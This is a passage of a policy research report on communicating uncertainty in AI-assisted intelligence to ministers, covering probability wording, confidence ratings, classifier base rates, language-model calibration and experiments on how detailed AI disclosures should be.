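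The label raised the credibility of false food posts even among participants with unusually negative views of AI, which is relevant to sceptical officials. The increase was 0.69 points, about half that among participants with unusually positive views. The sceptics' general distrust of AI reduced the label's effect on false posts, but also led them to mark down true posts more.

### Would AI take politics out of intelligence?

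On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 intelligence products. According to a CIA press release (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. An internal review under Michael Ellis, the deputy director, also found that they fell short of analytic standards. The agency added that they were not independent of political considerations.

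The agency published redacted versions of three. One was about women who promote white racially motivated extremism, another about pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the third about the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. In the press release, the agency faults them for departing from "the President's expectations" that CIA staff remain independent of any agenda, but doesn't identify a specific error of evidence or reasoning in any of them. Readers will disagree about whether the retractions corrected political bias or were an example of it. Nobody outside government can assess the other 16 products.

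Seven weeks later, Ellis announced the CIA's AI-produced report and said that AI would help compare drafts with the agency's standards. A commentator for Liberty Nation News went further and argued that AI could remove political bias from intelligence reports. In the same article, the commentator opposed replacing human judgement with AI, saying that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

There is a reasonable case for using AI as a checker, because it can apply the same criteria to the three-hundredth draft as to the first, checking whether each paper identifies its main sources, considers other explanations and uses the standard terms for probability. A human reviewer gets tired, may know the author and probably knows what the director wants to hear. Auditors can also test a model in ways that are impractical with people. They could change the name of the country or political movement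 in a draft and see whether the model's verdict changes when they rerun the check. A human reviewer who had seen the first version would guess what they were doing.

People choose a checker's data, write its prompts and decide what counts as a failure. If engineers trained one with the 19 products as examples of bias and the remaining reports as examples of good work, it would learn to reproduce the board's choices, including any political bias in them. The choice of prompt can also affect the result, even when each option sounds neutral. The paper on contraceptive shortages might fail a test that asked whether it promoted a policy viewpoint, and pass one that asked whether the evidence supported its economic forecast.

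Consistency also has a drawback. Ten reviewers with different political leanings will make different mistakes, and some will catch what others miss. A single model with a political leaning will apply it to every draft, and readers may mistake the lack of disagreement for objectivity.

The case for AI is therefore strongest for narrow standards that people already agree on, such as whether a paper uses the official probability terms, and weakest where people disagree about what counts as political. Those disagreements are also where whoever designed the check would benefit most from claiming that it is neutral. A policymaker who learned that a paper had "passed an automated objectivity review" would need to know who had defined objectivity. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a statement makes policymakers more likely to believe a paper.

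### Which routes have evidence behind them?

The evidence from people who work in government is uneven.

| Route | Evidence from officials | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A score looks like a measurement | Friedman and colleagues found that percentages did not make officials bolder | Whether a figure from a model has a different effect |
| Caveats drop out | The Butler Review documented this in the Iraq dossier | Whether AI makes it more common |
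| The machine seems neutral or complete | None found | The whole route, although Lin and Zhang offer it as an explanation for their results with the public |
| An early finding becomes an anchor | None found for machine findings | The whole route |

The Butler Review offers a parallel to anchoring that doesn't involve AI. It noted that the intelligence agencies would have had in mind Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, and that Iraq's sustained efforts to deceive United Nations inspectors would inevitably have influenced them. Logg's experiment with American national security professionals can't show whether a machine's finding anchors people, because the participants made their own estimates before seeing any advice. To test for this, researchers would have to show the machine's finding first and then measure how far later evidence moved people away from it.

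A reader can give machine findings too little weight on average and still overrate some of them. Evidence of distrust therefore does not rule out any of the four routes, although it seems to count against them all. The professionals in Logg's study gave algorithmic advice little weight, and the officials in the British exercise examined AI-enriched intelligence more closely than usual.

Suppose a minister thinks there is an even chance that a foreign government will break a treaty. Over several months she sees ten independent findings from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Five suggest that the government will break the treaty and five that it won't. The findings cancel out, so her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. But if she already favours sanctions and gives full weight to the five findings that support them and half weight to the others, she ends up at 89 per cent.

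On average, this minister gave the model's findings three-quarters of the weight they deserved. A study that reported only her average would record her as distrusting AI, even though the model's findings had made her almost certain of something they did not support. To detect this, researchers would need to ask policymakers what they believe before showing them a finding, then compare how they treat welcome and unwelcome findings.

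## Which caveats do decision-makers understand?

A minister can interpret a caveat differently from the analyst who wrote it, even when the wording reaches her unchanged. Experiments suggest that readers understand the intended probability better from a number, or from a word with its numerical range beside it, than from a word alone. Many also treat a confidence rating as a second statement of probability. Most of these results come from members of the public and analysts, and there seems to be no published test of how ministers or senior officials interpret caveats on AI-produced findings.

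The UK government says that analysts "will always communicate what doubt remains" in their key judgements. They could do so in several ways.

| Form | What a minister might read |
|---|---|
| Probability word | "It is likely that a second brigade will arrive." |
| Word with its range | "It is likely (55–75%) that a second brigade will arrive." |
| Single number | "There is a 65% chance that a second brigade will arrive." |
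| Range | "The chance that a second brigade will arrive is between 40% and 85%." |
| Confidence rating | "We have low confidence in this judgement." |
| Natural frequency | "Of every 100 accounts the software flagged, about 15 are fake." |
| General warning | "AI helped to produce this paper and can make mistakes." |

Asking readers which form of caveat they prefer won't show which one they understand. Research on probability words has found no relationship between whether people think they have communicated successfully and whether they have, so an analyst and a minister could misunderstand each other for years without noticing.

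### Words and numbers

"Likely" covers 55 to 75 per cent on the British Probability Yardstick and 55 to 80 per cent on the American scale, but few readers know these ranges by heart. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested different ways of showing the American figures to 924 people online. One group saw the range in brackets after the word, another could click to open the full table, a third could hover over the word to see the range, and a fourth saw only the words. Participants then gave the range of probabilities they thought each statement conveyed.

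Participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 66 per cent with the brackets and 32 per cent with words alone. Neither the table nor the pop-up made a substantial difference. A minister who reads "likely" in a key judgement and would have to turn to another page for the Yardstick is in much the same position as the participants who could have opened the table.

The overlap figures understate how closely readers agreed with the official ranges. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 per cent is entirely within the American range but covers only 10 of its 25 points, so the measure counts the reader's precision as disagreement. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty. Agreement rose, but the differences between the formats hardly changed. They concluded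 that agencies' current methods are "ineffective at coordinating the meaning" of such words between the people who write intelligence and those who read it.

If putting numbers in brackets after probability words helps readers, the numbers alone may account for the benefit. Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, beat words alone on three measures of agreement with the official scale. They also helped readers distinguish low probabilities from high ones, and led to fewer answers of "50 per cent" from people who may have meant that they didn't know. Adding the word to the number brought no further benefit.

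Agencies could instead keep the words and change their definitions to suit readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from what people already take each term to mean. Readers understood these scales better than the ones the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence then used. The method that worked especially well asks people how well a term such as "likely" describes each of a range of probabilities, such as 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Such scales should reduce misreading on average, but they can't help a reader whose own idea of "likely" is unusual, and one such reader matters when there are only a few ministers in the room.

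Showing probabilities visually doesn't seem to solve the problem either. A review by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes a 2025 experiment by Dhami, Witt and De Werd that compared words with visual displays. Intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in probability when they saw words, but they were inconsistent whichever format they saw.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words express an implied recommendation more clearly than they express a probability, while numbers do the reverse. "There is some chance of an attack" and "an attack is unlikely" could both describe a probability of 20 per cent, but the first sounds like a reason to prepare and the second like a reason not to. A busy minister may find the implied recommendation useful, but it is awkward for analysts, who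 are supposed to inform her decision without making it for her.

The same experiments offer analysts no simple rule for appearing credible, because the better format for a low-probability forecast depended on the outcome, which analysts can't know in advance. Numbers made the forecaster more credible than words if the event happened, but less credible if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

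### What readers prefer

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) asked about preferences and tested comprehension across two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants. The first included 41 intelligence analysts, whom they treated as expert readers.

Most of the non-experts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about equally divided. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative, so some analysts seem to have preferred words even though they thought words were less informative. Because there were only 41 analysts, the share of such analysts who prefer numbers could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. It is also unclear whether ministers would answer like the analysts, who write these words as part of their job, or like the non-experts.

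The comprehension results were less encouraging than the preferences. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for their best estimate of the probability that "likely" conveys and, after some other tasks, for the lowest and highest values it could mean. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts gave incoherent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". For example, someone might say that "likely" means 80 per cent and later say that it means 75 per cent at most. Defining these words on a scale can't give them a fixed meaning for readers who change their own interpretation within one sitting.

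The case for numbers is therefore stronger than a poll of readers would suggest. Friedman and colleagues tested readers and found little support for the usual objection that precise figures would make officials rash. A minister can also compare a number directly with the probability at which she would act.

### Do readers understand confidence ratings?

A confidence rating should show how firmly an estimate is based, so a lower rating should widen the range readers consider plausible but leave its centre roughly where it was. If two papers both put the chance of a second brigade at 65 per cent, a reader of the high-confidence paper might think the true figure lies between 60 and 70 per cent, while a reader of the low-confidence paper might allow anything from 40 to 85 per cent.

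For both experts and non-experts in Irwin and Mandel's study, the confidence terms affected the position of their estimates more than the width. Someone reading "likely, with low confidence" in this way might lower their estimate from 65 to 50 per cent without becoming any less sure of it. A minister who made that mistake would think reinforcement was as likely as not, when the analyst meant that it was probable but the evidence was thin.

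Questions from senior American readers have also revealed confusion when likelihood and confidence appear in the same sentence, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which educates US intelligence officers. The paper, based on information up to April 2019, cites an official survey of reader feedback on intelligence about the 2014 Ukraine–Russia crisis. The evidence therefore comes from people who read actual intelligence products, but the released text doesn't give the number who were confused.

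Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, tried to fix this in 2013 after senior readers complained. He ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in material for the President's Daily Brief and in National Intelligence Council papers. The change entered the American analytic standards in January 2015. According to the National Intelligence University, the confusion persisted and agencies kept arguing about what the ratings meant.

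Part of the difficulty is that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. The paper gives two example judgements about a war between the fictional states of Sylvania and Freedonia. It accepts "probably will invade" made with moderate confidence, but calls "almost certainly will invade" made with low confidence nonsensical.

If low confidence means that new information could easily change the estimate, it is hard to reconcile with "almost certain". A good estimate equals the average of the values it might move to, weighted by how probable each move is, because otherwise the analyst would already have reason to change it. An estimate of 60 per cent could move to 90 or 30 per cent tomorrow with equal probability, since these average to 60. But an estimate of 97 per cent can have at most a 6 per cent chance of falling to 50, because a greater chance would bring the average below 97 even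 if the estimate rose to 100 in every other case. An analyst who thinks a large fall is more probable than that should choose a weaker term than "almost certain".

The other difficulty is that one confidence rating covers several kinds of doubt. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose separating them into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far the estimate would respond to new information. Instead of "low confidence", an analyst assessing the garrison might write that the judgement depends on one machine-translated call, that competent colleagues put the chance anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent, or that satellite images due tomorrow could settle the matter.

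Friedman and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals these three kinds of information, and each had a different effect on how they evaluated high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. This seems to conflict with Irwin and Mandel's finding that even experts confuse probability with confidence, but the two studies probably tested different things. Readers can use a reason for doubt when it is described to them, but have difficulty with a single word that stands for several reasons at once.

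A minister who is told only that analysts have "low confidence" in an estimate can't tell whether waiting for more evidence would help. Suppose she would send troops only if the chance of reinforcement were above 80 per cent, and the estimate is 60. If tomorrow's images could move it to 90 or 30, she should probably wait a day. But waiting won't help if the analysts' doubt comes from a disagreement that no forthcoming evidence will resolve.

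AI makes it easier to give a useful reason for uncertainty, because some machine errors are easy to check. A minister who reads "Software translated the call and no linguist has listened to it" learns why the evidence is weak and what she could ask for. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports research by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that users benefit most when a system explains why its output is uncertain. The laboratory also distinguishes uncertainty that more information could reduce from randomness that it couldn't, a distinction close to Friedman and Zeckhauser's third kind of confidence.

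Readers learn little from a rating that seldom varies. The National Intelligence University describes an apparent tendency for most American products to default to "moderate", and a reader who sees that rating on nearly every paper will reasonably start to ignore it. Caution might explain the tendency. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* notes that some scholars expect national security officials to be underconfident because their professional culture discourages analytic risks, although its own results pointed to overconfidence.

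### Ninety per cent of what?

A model's performance figures usually describe how it behaves across many cases, but the minister wants to know about the cases in front of her. Neither words nor confidence ratings were designed to deal with this problem.

This example reuses the election classifier with slightly different invented figures. The classifier screens 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a foreign operation. It catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 (5 per cent) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, about 15 per cent, belong to the operation. An analyst could accurately describe this result in three ways.

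| Caveat | What a hurried reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| "The classifier detects 90 per cent of the operation's accounts." | A flagged account is 90 per cent certain to be hostile. |
| "It is highly unlikely that any one flagged account belongs to the operation." | The classifier found nothing worth pursuing. |
| "Of every 100 accounts flagged, about 15 belong to the operation and 85 do not." | Most flagged accounts are innocent, but the list is worth checking. |

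The first caveat leads to the "90 per cent certain" reading because it gives the right number for a different question. It is the probability that the classifier flags an account if the account is hostile. The minister needs the probability that an account is hostile if the classifier has flagged it:

P(flagged | hostile) = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

P(hostile | flagged) = 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

The classifier's overall accuracy of 95 per cent would be no better as a caveat, because a program that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate.

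The second caveat applies the Yardstick correctly, since 15 per cent falls within "highly unlikely". It could still mislead for the reason Collins and Mandel identified, which is that "highly unlikely" sounds like advice to drop the matter. Yet a flagged account is about 15 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random, and the 585 flagged accounts include nine-tenths of the operation's accounts.

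The third caveat is a natural frequency, which gives counts of cases instead of a percentage or a word. Psychologists have found, mostly with medical test results, that people make fewer mistakes of the first kind when they see counts. The reader can see what total the 15 is taken from, and that most of the flagged people have done nothing wrong. But nobody appears to have tested natural frequencies on policymakers reading intelligence, or asked policymakers whether they like the format. Some policymakers might find a sentence about 100 imaginary accounts childish.

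Even this version hides an assumption. Outside an invented example, nobody knows that 100 of the accounts are hostile. If b is the share of all the accounts that belong to the operation, the share of flagged accounts that do is

0.9b ÷ (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

| Hostile accounts among the 10,000 | Hostile accounts among every 100 flagged |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 15 |
| 500 | about 49 |

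The classifier is equally good in every row. An analyst who knew only that between 20 and 500 accounts were hostile would have to tell the minister that between 3 and 49 of every 100 flagged accounts were hostile. A single figure of 15 would wrongly suggest that someone had counted them. Checking a random sample of flagged accounts would narrow the range. If investigators checked 60 and confirmed 9 as hostile, the estimate would still be 15 per cent, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 26 per cent.

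Readers used to seeing brackets after probability words could misinterpret such a range. In "likely (55–75%)", the range defines the word and is the same in every paper. The classifier's range describes what the analysts don't know about this particular brigade, and more checking would narrow it. A minister who had learned to skim past the definitions might skim past the classifier's range as well.

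### When a language model expresses the doubt

A language model can express uncertainty in sentences instead of giving only a score. Whether this helps readers depends on what the model writes and whether the uncertainty it expresses is well founded.

A model assigns a probability to each option before it answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers can record these probabilities, but ordinary users don't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used them to compare models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and people's confidence distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

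Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that "there's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know." People generally overestimated the accuracy of answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely.

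An intelligence assessment differs from a quiz answer, but it also contains paragraphs of explanation. If length alone raises readers' confidence, a fluent two-page draft could seem better supported than a short note based on the same intercepted call. Models have become much more accurate since the first version of the paper appeared in January 2024, which should shrink the calibration gap for readers who already thought the models were that good. Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily help readers find the remaining errors, which may be harder to notice when they are rare.

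The two gaps also show the limits of a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Suppose a model gives a minister ten answers, of which six are right, and she is 90 per cent confident in each. A warning reduces her confidence in every answer to 60 per cent. Her average confidence now matches the model's accuracy, but she still can't tell which four answers are wrong. If she acts only on answers she is at least 80 per cent confident in, she will now reject all ten, including the six that are right. A caveat on each answer could do better if it left her at least 80 per cent confident in the right answers and less than 80 per cent confident in the wrong ones.

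Small differences in a caveat's wording can change how readers respond to it. In one experiment, people answered medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its responses began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately, although they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. An analyst rewriting a model's draft in official prose might well replace the first kind of phrase with the second. Readers might then pay less attention to the doubt, even though the facts were the same.

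Careful wording can't help if a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes research in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting American football results. Both tended to be overconfident. Steyvers and Peters (2025) reviewed how well models can judge their own knowledge and found that people and models sometimes appear similar in this respect, but that many differences remain. Until someone has checked a particular model's stated doubts against its record, its "I'm fairly confident" gives a minister little information. She would also be judging it by what she has learned about when confident people are bluffing.

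Readers don't always trust an AI system more when it shows which parts of its answer are doubtful. Researchers gave 148 people AI-generated answers along with an assessment of how factual each part was. Some versions highlighted the doubtful parts or the reliable ones. Others removed the doubtful parts or made them vaguer. People trusted the answers more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer, and thought them just as good. This trust could be justified if the deleted material was wrong. But an analyst who removes every weak passage from an AI draft also removes the reader's only sign that the model was less reliable on that subject.

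According to the review by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a 2020 master's thesis by Siegling found that people lost less trust after an AI system failed if it had disclosed its uncertainty. They also preferred such systems, which seems to contradict the experiment with 148 people. One possible reason is that Siegling's participants saw the system fail, while readers of a single answer had no reason to value the warning. Ministers read intelligence for months or years, so their experience would probably be closer to that of Siegling's participants, if they ever learned which judgements were wrong.

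In another study in the same review, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, novices slowed down and thought more analytically when they received a clear explanation of a prediction's uncertainty. A minister with five minutes to read the whole briefing pack may not have time to do this, even if she fully understands the caveat.

### What is known about senior readers

No published experiment on AI-derived findings appears to have tested any of the seven forms with ministers or senior officials. The British exercise came closest because its participants discussed a classifier's output, but Hughes and colleagues didn't report comparing caveats. The participants' requests for assurance don't show whether they would have understood an error rate.

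Most of the evidence on senior readers of ordinary intelligence concerns their difficulties. Besides the American complaints about confidence ratings, it includes interviews with very senior readers of military intelligence in Norway, mostly admirals and generals. They generally found it hard to think about uncertainty analytically, though they were open to changes in how analysts express it. The professionals Friedman and Zeckhauser studied did respond to different reasons for doubt, but none of those reasons involved AI.

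Current work concentrates on the people who produce intelligence. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, explores visual signs that could mark uncertain passages in a language model's summaries, mainly for intelligence analysis. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory planned to show analysts at four American national laboratories model outputs that expressed uncertainty in different ways, then ask how they interpreted each one and which they preferred. The study was still awaiting ethical approval when the laboratory published the plan in July 2025. The plan left a controlled comparison of the formats' effects on trust, reliance and accuracy for later research.

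## When should decision-makers be told that AI was used, and in how much detail?

A minister should be told that AI was used when an error by the model would change the judgement in front of her. Hughes and colleagues take roughly this position and would leave minor uses unmentioned. How much detail she needs is less clear. Longer disclosures lowered some measures of trust in two small experiments, but neither involved people who read intelligence reports.

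### Why not tell the reader every time?

One view is that decision-makers need only the analysts' judgement. Analysts are responsible for that judgement, and they have already examined the model's error rates and allowed for them in choosing terms such as "likely" and "low confidence". Mentioning the AI as well could lead the reader to allow for the same weakness twice. Suppose an analyst would put the chance of reinforcement at 75 per cent if a linguist had checked the machine translation of a call, but lowers it to 60 because nobody has. A minister who reads "60 per cent" beside a note about machine translation may take off another 15 points and end at 45, although the evidence supports 60.

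An official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues feared that detailed information about a tool could instead lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. A minister might be more impressed by a paragraph on how a classifier examined ten million posts than by one line from an embassy contact, even if the contact was in a better position to know.

A decision-maker can't properly weigh a judgement that depends on an AI model being right unless she knows about the model. Even careful analysts can't fully account for the model's possible errors on her behalf, because she may know things that they don't. An ally may have told her in private that the foreign government has learned to fool this kind of software. Or she may have read two papers from different departments that both rely on the same classifier. If each paper is 80 per cent likely to be right and their errors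 are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4 per cent. If both depend entirely on the classifier, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance is 20 per cent. Even if each department states its own uncertainty accurately, she may underestimate the chance that both are wrong if she doesn't know that they used the same classifier.

### How much depends on the model?

Hughes and colleagues say the need to mention AI depends on the context and on how much AI influenced the conclusions. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could overload the reader with unnecessary information. But if an AI finding was crucial, an error in it might invalidate the whole assessment.

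They add that analysts may need to give more detail about the AI's limits and testing if policymakers are generally sceptical of AI. The level of detail would then depend on policymakers' attitudes as well as the evidence. Those who admired AI would get less detail, though they might need the warning about its limits more.

Hughes and colleagues don't propose a way to measure influence, but a simple test is to ask what the estimate would be if the AI output were wrong. The figures in the three cases below are invented.

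Whether machine translation meets this test depends on how much the judgement relies on it. If the garrison judgement rests on one translated call that no linguist has heard, discovering a mistranslation might cut the estimate from 65 per cent to 20, so the minister should know that the call was machine-translated. If a dozen other reports point the same way, the same discovery might cut the estimate only to 60, which hardly justifies a sentence in a short paper. Once a linguist has checked the recording, there is little reason to mention the software.

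Triage is harder to judge because the mistake may be in material that nobody read. The ranking hardly matters when a paper reports something a person found in a highly ranked call, since the call exists however it was found, but it matters much more when the paper relies on having found nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that a brigade is coming and that, if it is, exactly one of 3,000 intercepted calls mentions it. Staff read the fifty calls that the model ranks highest and find no mention. Had they read all 3,000 and found none, they could have ruled the move out. If the model puts such a call in its top fifty 80 per cent of the time, there is still a 17 per cent chance that the brigade is coming. If it does so only half the time, the chance is 33 per cent.

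The minister may not need to hear about the ranking model, but she does need to be told, "Software selected 50 of the 3,000 calls, and staff read only those." British standards already require analysts to identify critical gaps, so including this sentence would need no new rule.

The case for telling decision-makers that AI was used is clearest when a classifier supplies the key finding. If software attributes a network of accounts to a foreign government and no other evidence links them, an accusation has no basis if the software is wrong. Disclosure may not be enough in such cases. Hughes and colleagues conclude that basing a strategic decision solely on a complex model that people can't interpret would seriously challenge analytical rigour and transparency. They see more value in using such models at earlier stages of the work.

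The risk of error from small uses of AI can also add up. If a judgement needs a translation, a ranking and a summary all to be right, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 86 per cent of the time. An analyst who applied the test to each model separately might mention none of them. It makes more sense to ask what would happen if any AI output in the chain were wrong.

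Participants in the CETaS research generally agreed that most finished papers may need to say only that AI was used. This seems a poor compromise, because a bare mention of AI gives ministers a reason to worry without telling them what the risk is, and some readers may take it to mean that a machine did everything. A specific caveat, such as that no linguist has checked a translated call, takes hardly any more room.

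### From technical metrics to one rating

If a paper says little about the model, the reader depends on how well the analyst has summed up the model's reliability. Hughes and colleagues propose a procedure for summing it up, which they call dimensionality reduction, a statistical term for describing data with fewer variables.

1. The analyst receives technical metrics and information about the model's origins. The metrics include error rates, precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of the items sought that the model finds). The information about origins covers the training data and the model itself.
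2. The analyst simplifies all this into two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines these into one "statistical confidence" rating, which expresses the overall uncertainty of the model's outputs.
4. The rating helps the analyst to choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and to write the confidence statement.

The minister sees only the result of the last step, so she might read "likely" and "moderate confidence" without learning that a statistical confidence rating existed. Hughes and colleagues argue that this fits current practice, since British assessments already condense several kinds of doubt about sources and content into the same two kinds of statement.

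The analyst loses information with each simplification. For example, two classifiers might search 10,000 accounts for 200 fakes. The first flags 100 accounts, all fake, and misses the other 100 fakes. The second flags 300, which include all 200 fakes and 100 genuine voters. Each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 99 per cent accurate, and that figure wouldn't help a minister choose between them. She would be much safer with the first if she planned to name the flagged accounts in public, but she would need the second if she wanted to know that no fakes remained.

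Combining accuracy with consistency loses more information. Hughes and colleagues give no formula, so this example assumes that the analyst scores each measure from 1 to 3 and adds the scores.

| | New system | Old system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in tests | 95% (3 points) | 80% (1 point) |
| Historic consistency | One month in use (1 point) | Steady for five years (3 points) |
| Total | 4 points | 4 points |
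| Statistical confidence | Moderate | Moderate |

The old system is probably right about 80 per cent of the time on the present task too. The new one might be right 95 per cent of the time, or only 65 per cent on material unlike its test data. If both are equally likely, its expected accuracy is also 80 per cent. Giving both systems the same rating therefore does no harm to a minister who must act at once on a single finding.

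It could mislead her if she has time to ask for more work. Testing the new system on a few hundred accounts whose owners are known would show which accuracy figure applies. The same test would reveal little about the old system, so in that case she would do better to ask for a different source. The new system's mistakes would also tend to occur together. The chance that two of its findings are both wrong is about 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the old system, so a second finding from it is weaker corroboration than it appears.

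The confidence statement can supply much of the information that the rating leaves out, because it gives the reason for the doubt and, according to the UK government, can also explain how analysts could increase their confidence. For the new system, an analyst might write, "The software did well in tests but has been in use for only a month. Checking it against known accounts would take two days." The rating could still help analysts apply a common standard, provided that it doesn't replace the reason in the paper.

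Historic consistency is also difficult to establish. Participants in the CETaS research asked how anyone could build credibility for a model without a track record, perhaps because it suits only one very specific task. A long record can also mislead. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data came to differ from the training data. If an agency replaces its language model every few months, much of the record describes the performance of earlier models.

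### Technical annexes and expert briefings

Because technical knowledge varied so much among the officials in the CETaS exercise, Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting information in layers. The assessment itself should always make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge. Readers who want more could ask for metrics and other details of the system's performance and limits, perhaps in a technical annex.

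In the election case, the layers might contain the following.

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assessment | "It is likely that a foreign state runs these accounts. We have low confidence because software identified them and staff have checked only 60." |
| Annex on request | Missed accounts and false alarms in tests, results for the 60 accounts, origin of the training data, and who tested the software and for what purpose |

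Much of the annex could come from a model card, a standard record of a model's training data, intended uses and limitations.

An annex helps only people who think to ask for it, so the main reason for doubt has to appear in the assessment itself. A private secretary or adviser would probably read the annex for the minister and decide which weaknesses to pass on. Hughes and colleagues recommend training decision-makers' staff as well as decision-makers, which would make relying on staff in this way less risky. Analysts would also have to write the annex before anyone asked for it, or it might arrive after the decision. Annexes take a lot of work and few people will read them, which is a good reason to write them only for judgements that depend heavily on AI.

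Hughes and colleagues also propose offering officials a short expert briefing before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI-enriched intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would arrange it, drawing on the government's chief scientific advisers and scientific advisory councils. Officials would learn about the model's limits and could consider the confidence ratings before the meeting. Participants in the exercise wanted such briefings and considered the technical expert in the room essential.

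The briefing would be optional, and a minister in a crisis may skip it for lack of time. Officials who find technical subjects embarrassing may be especially likely to stay away. Hughes and colleagues also want the briefing held immediately before the decision, which leaves no time to fix any problems it reveals. If officials learn ten minutes before a meeting that nobody has tested the classifier on accounts in the relevant language, they can postpone the decision or discount the finding, but they can't get the test done. A briefing the day before would be harder to arrange but might lead to better evidence.

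Access to experts does not guarantee understanding either. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, struggled with key terms, statistics and data visualisation. He had the government's scientific advisers to explain them. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, said that his counterparts in Europe had also complained about their leaders' scientific understanding. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that senior decision-makers need some technical training. It is also a reason to ask them to interpret as few statistics as possible.

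Annexes and optional briefings could leave the less technical officials further behind than they were in the exercise, because the officials who know most about AI may also be the ones who request the annex and attend the briefing. A chair could have the adviser brief everyone together, then ask the least technical members for their views first. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would help.

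### What happens when readers get more detail?

Two experiments published in 2026 varied how detailed AI disclosures were. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, recruited 40 people on and around a research campus and analysed results from 34. Everyone first read four news articles with no disclosure. They then read eight more, which carried one-line disclosures for some participants and detailed ones for others. ChatGPT had either made small changes to the articles or written most of the text.

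For articles with small changes, the one-line version mentioned only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed version listed tasks that AI had supported, said a journalist had approved the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated their trust, decided whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet and could spend a token to see an article's original source.

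| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Political articles whose source readers checked | 37% | 42% | 54% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Detailed disclosures lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, which are closer to what a minister reads. The apparently large fall in subscriptions involves very few people, and the overall difference between detailed disclosure and no disclosure narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was clearest for articles written largely by AI, where the published figures imply that 4 of 18 readers would subscribe after a detailed disclosure.

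Prajod and colleagues conclude that disclosures reduce trust when they are detailed but not when they are one line long. But the detailed statements also revealed more about what AI had done. Learning that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking gave readers better grounds for doubt than reading about an "extra layer" of editing. The session without disclosure always came first, so comparisons with it may also partly reflect practice or tiredness.

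Although detail lowered some measures of trust, 22 of the 34 participants preferred detailed disclosures. Eleven preferred one line, and eight of those suggested a short notice that readers could open for more information, much like the layered format. Prajod and colleagues had told participants to read the disclosures, but six of the original 40 said they had not noticed or read the statement in at least one session and were excluded. A minister with a full reading pack could easily miss a disclosure too.

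In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, replies from AI accounts on social media. One group saw no label, a second saw the label "AI social bots", and a third saw the same label and could hover over it to learn that a large language model powered the replies. The simple label increased trust in the bot, but the label with the added explanation did not increase it significantly. Students in the third group also trusted the platform less than those who saw only the simple label.

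When the students then saw news posts with AI-generated pictures, the simple label reduced their trust in the content, and a more detailed label made them less willing to share the posts. They also looked at posts with the detailed label for less time, an average of 2.3 seconds compared with 2.8 for the simple label. The detailed label included an instruction to "carefully discern", so this warning may have had more effect than the technical detail.

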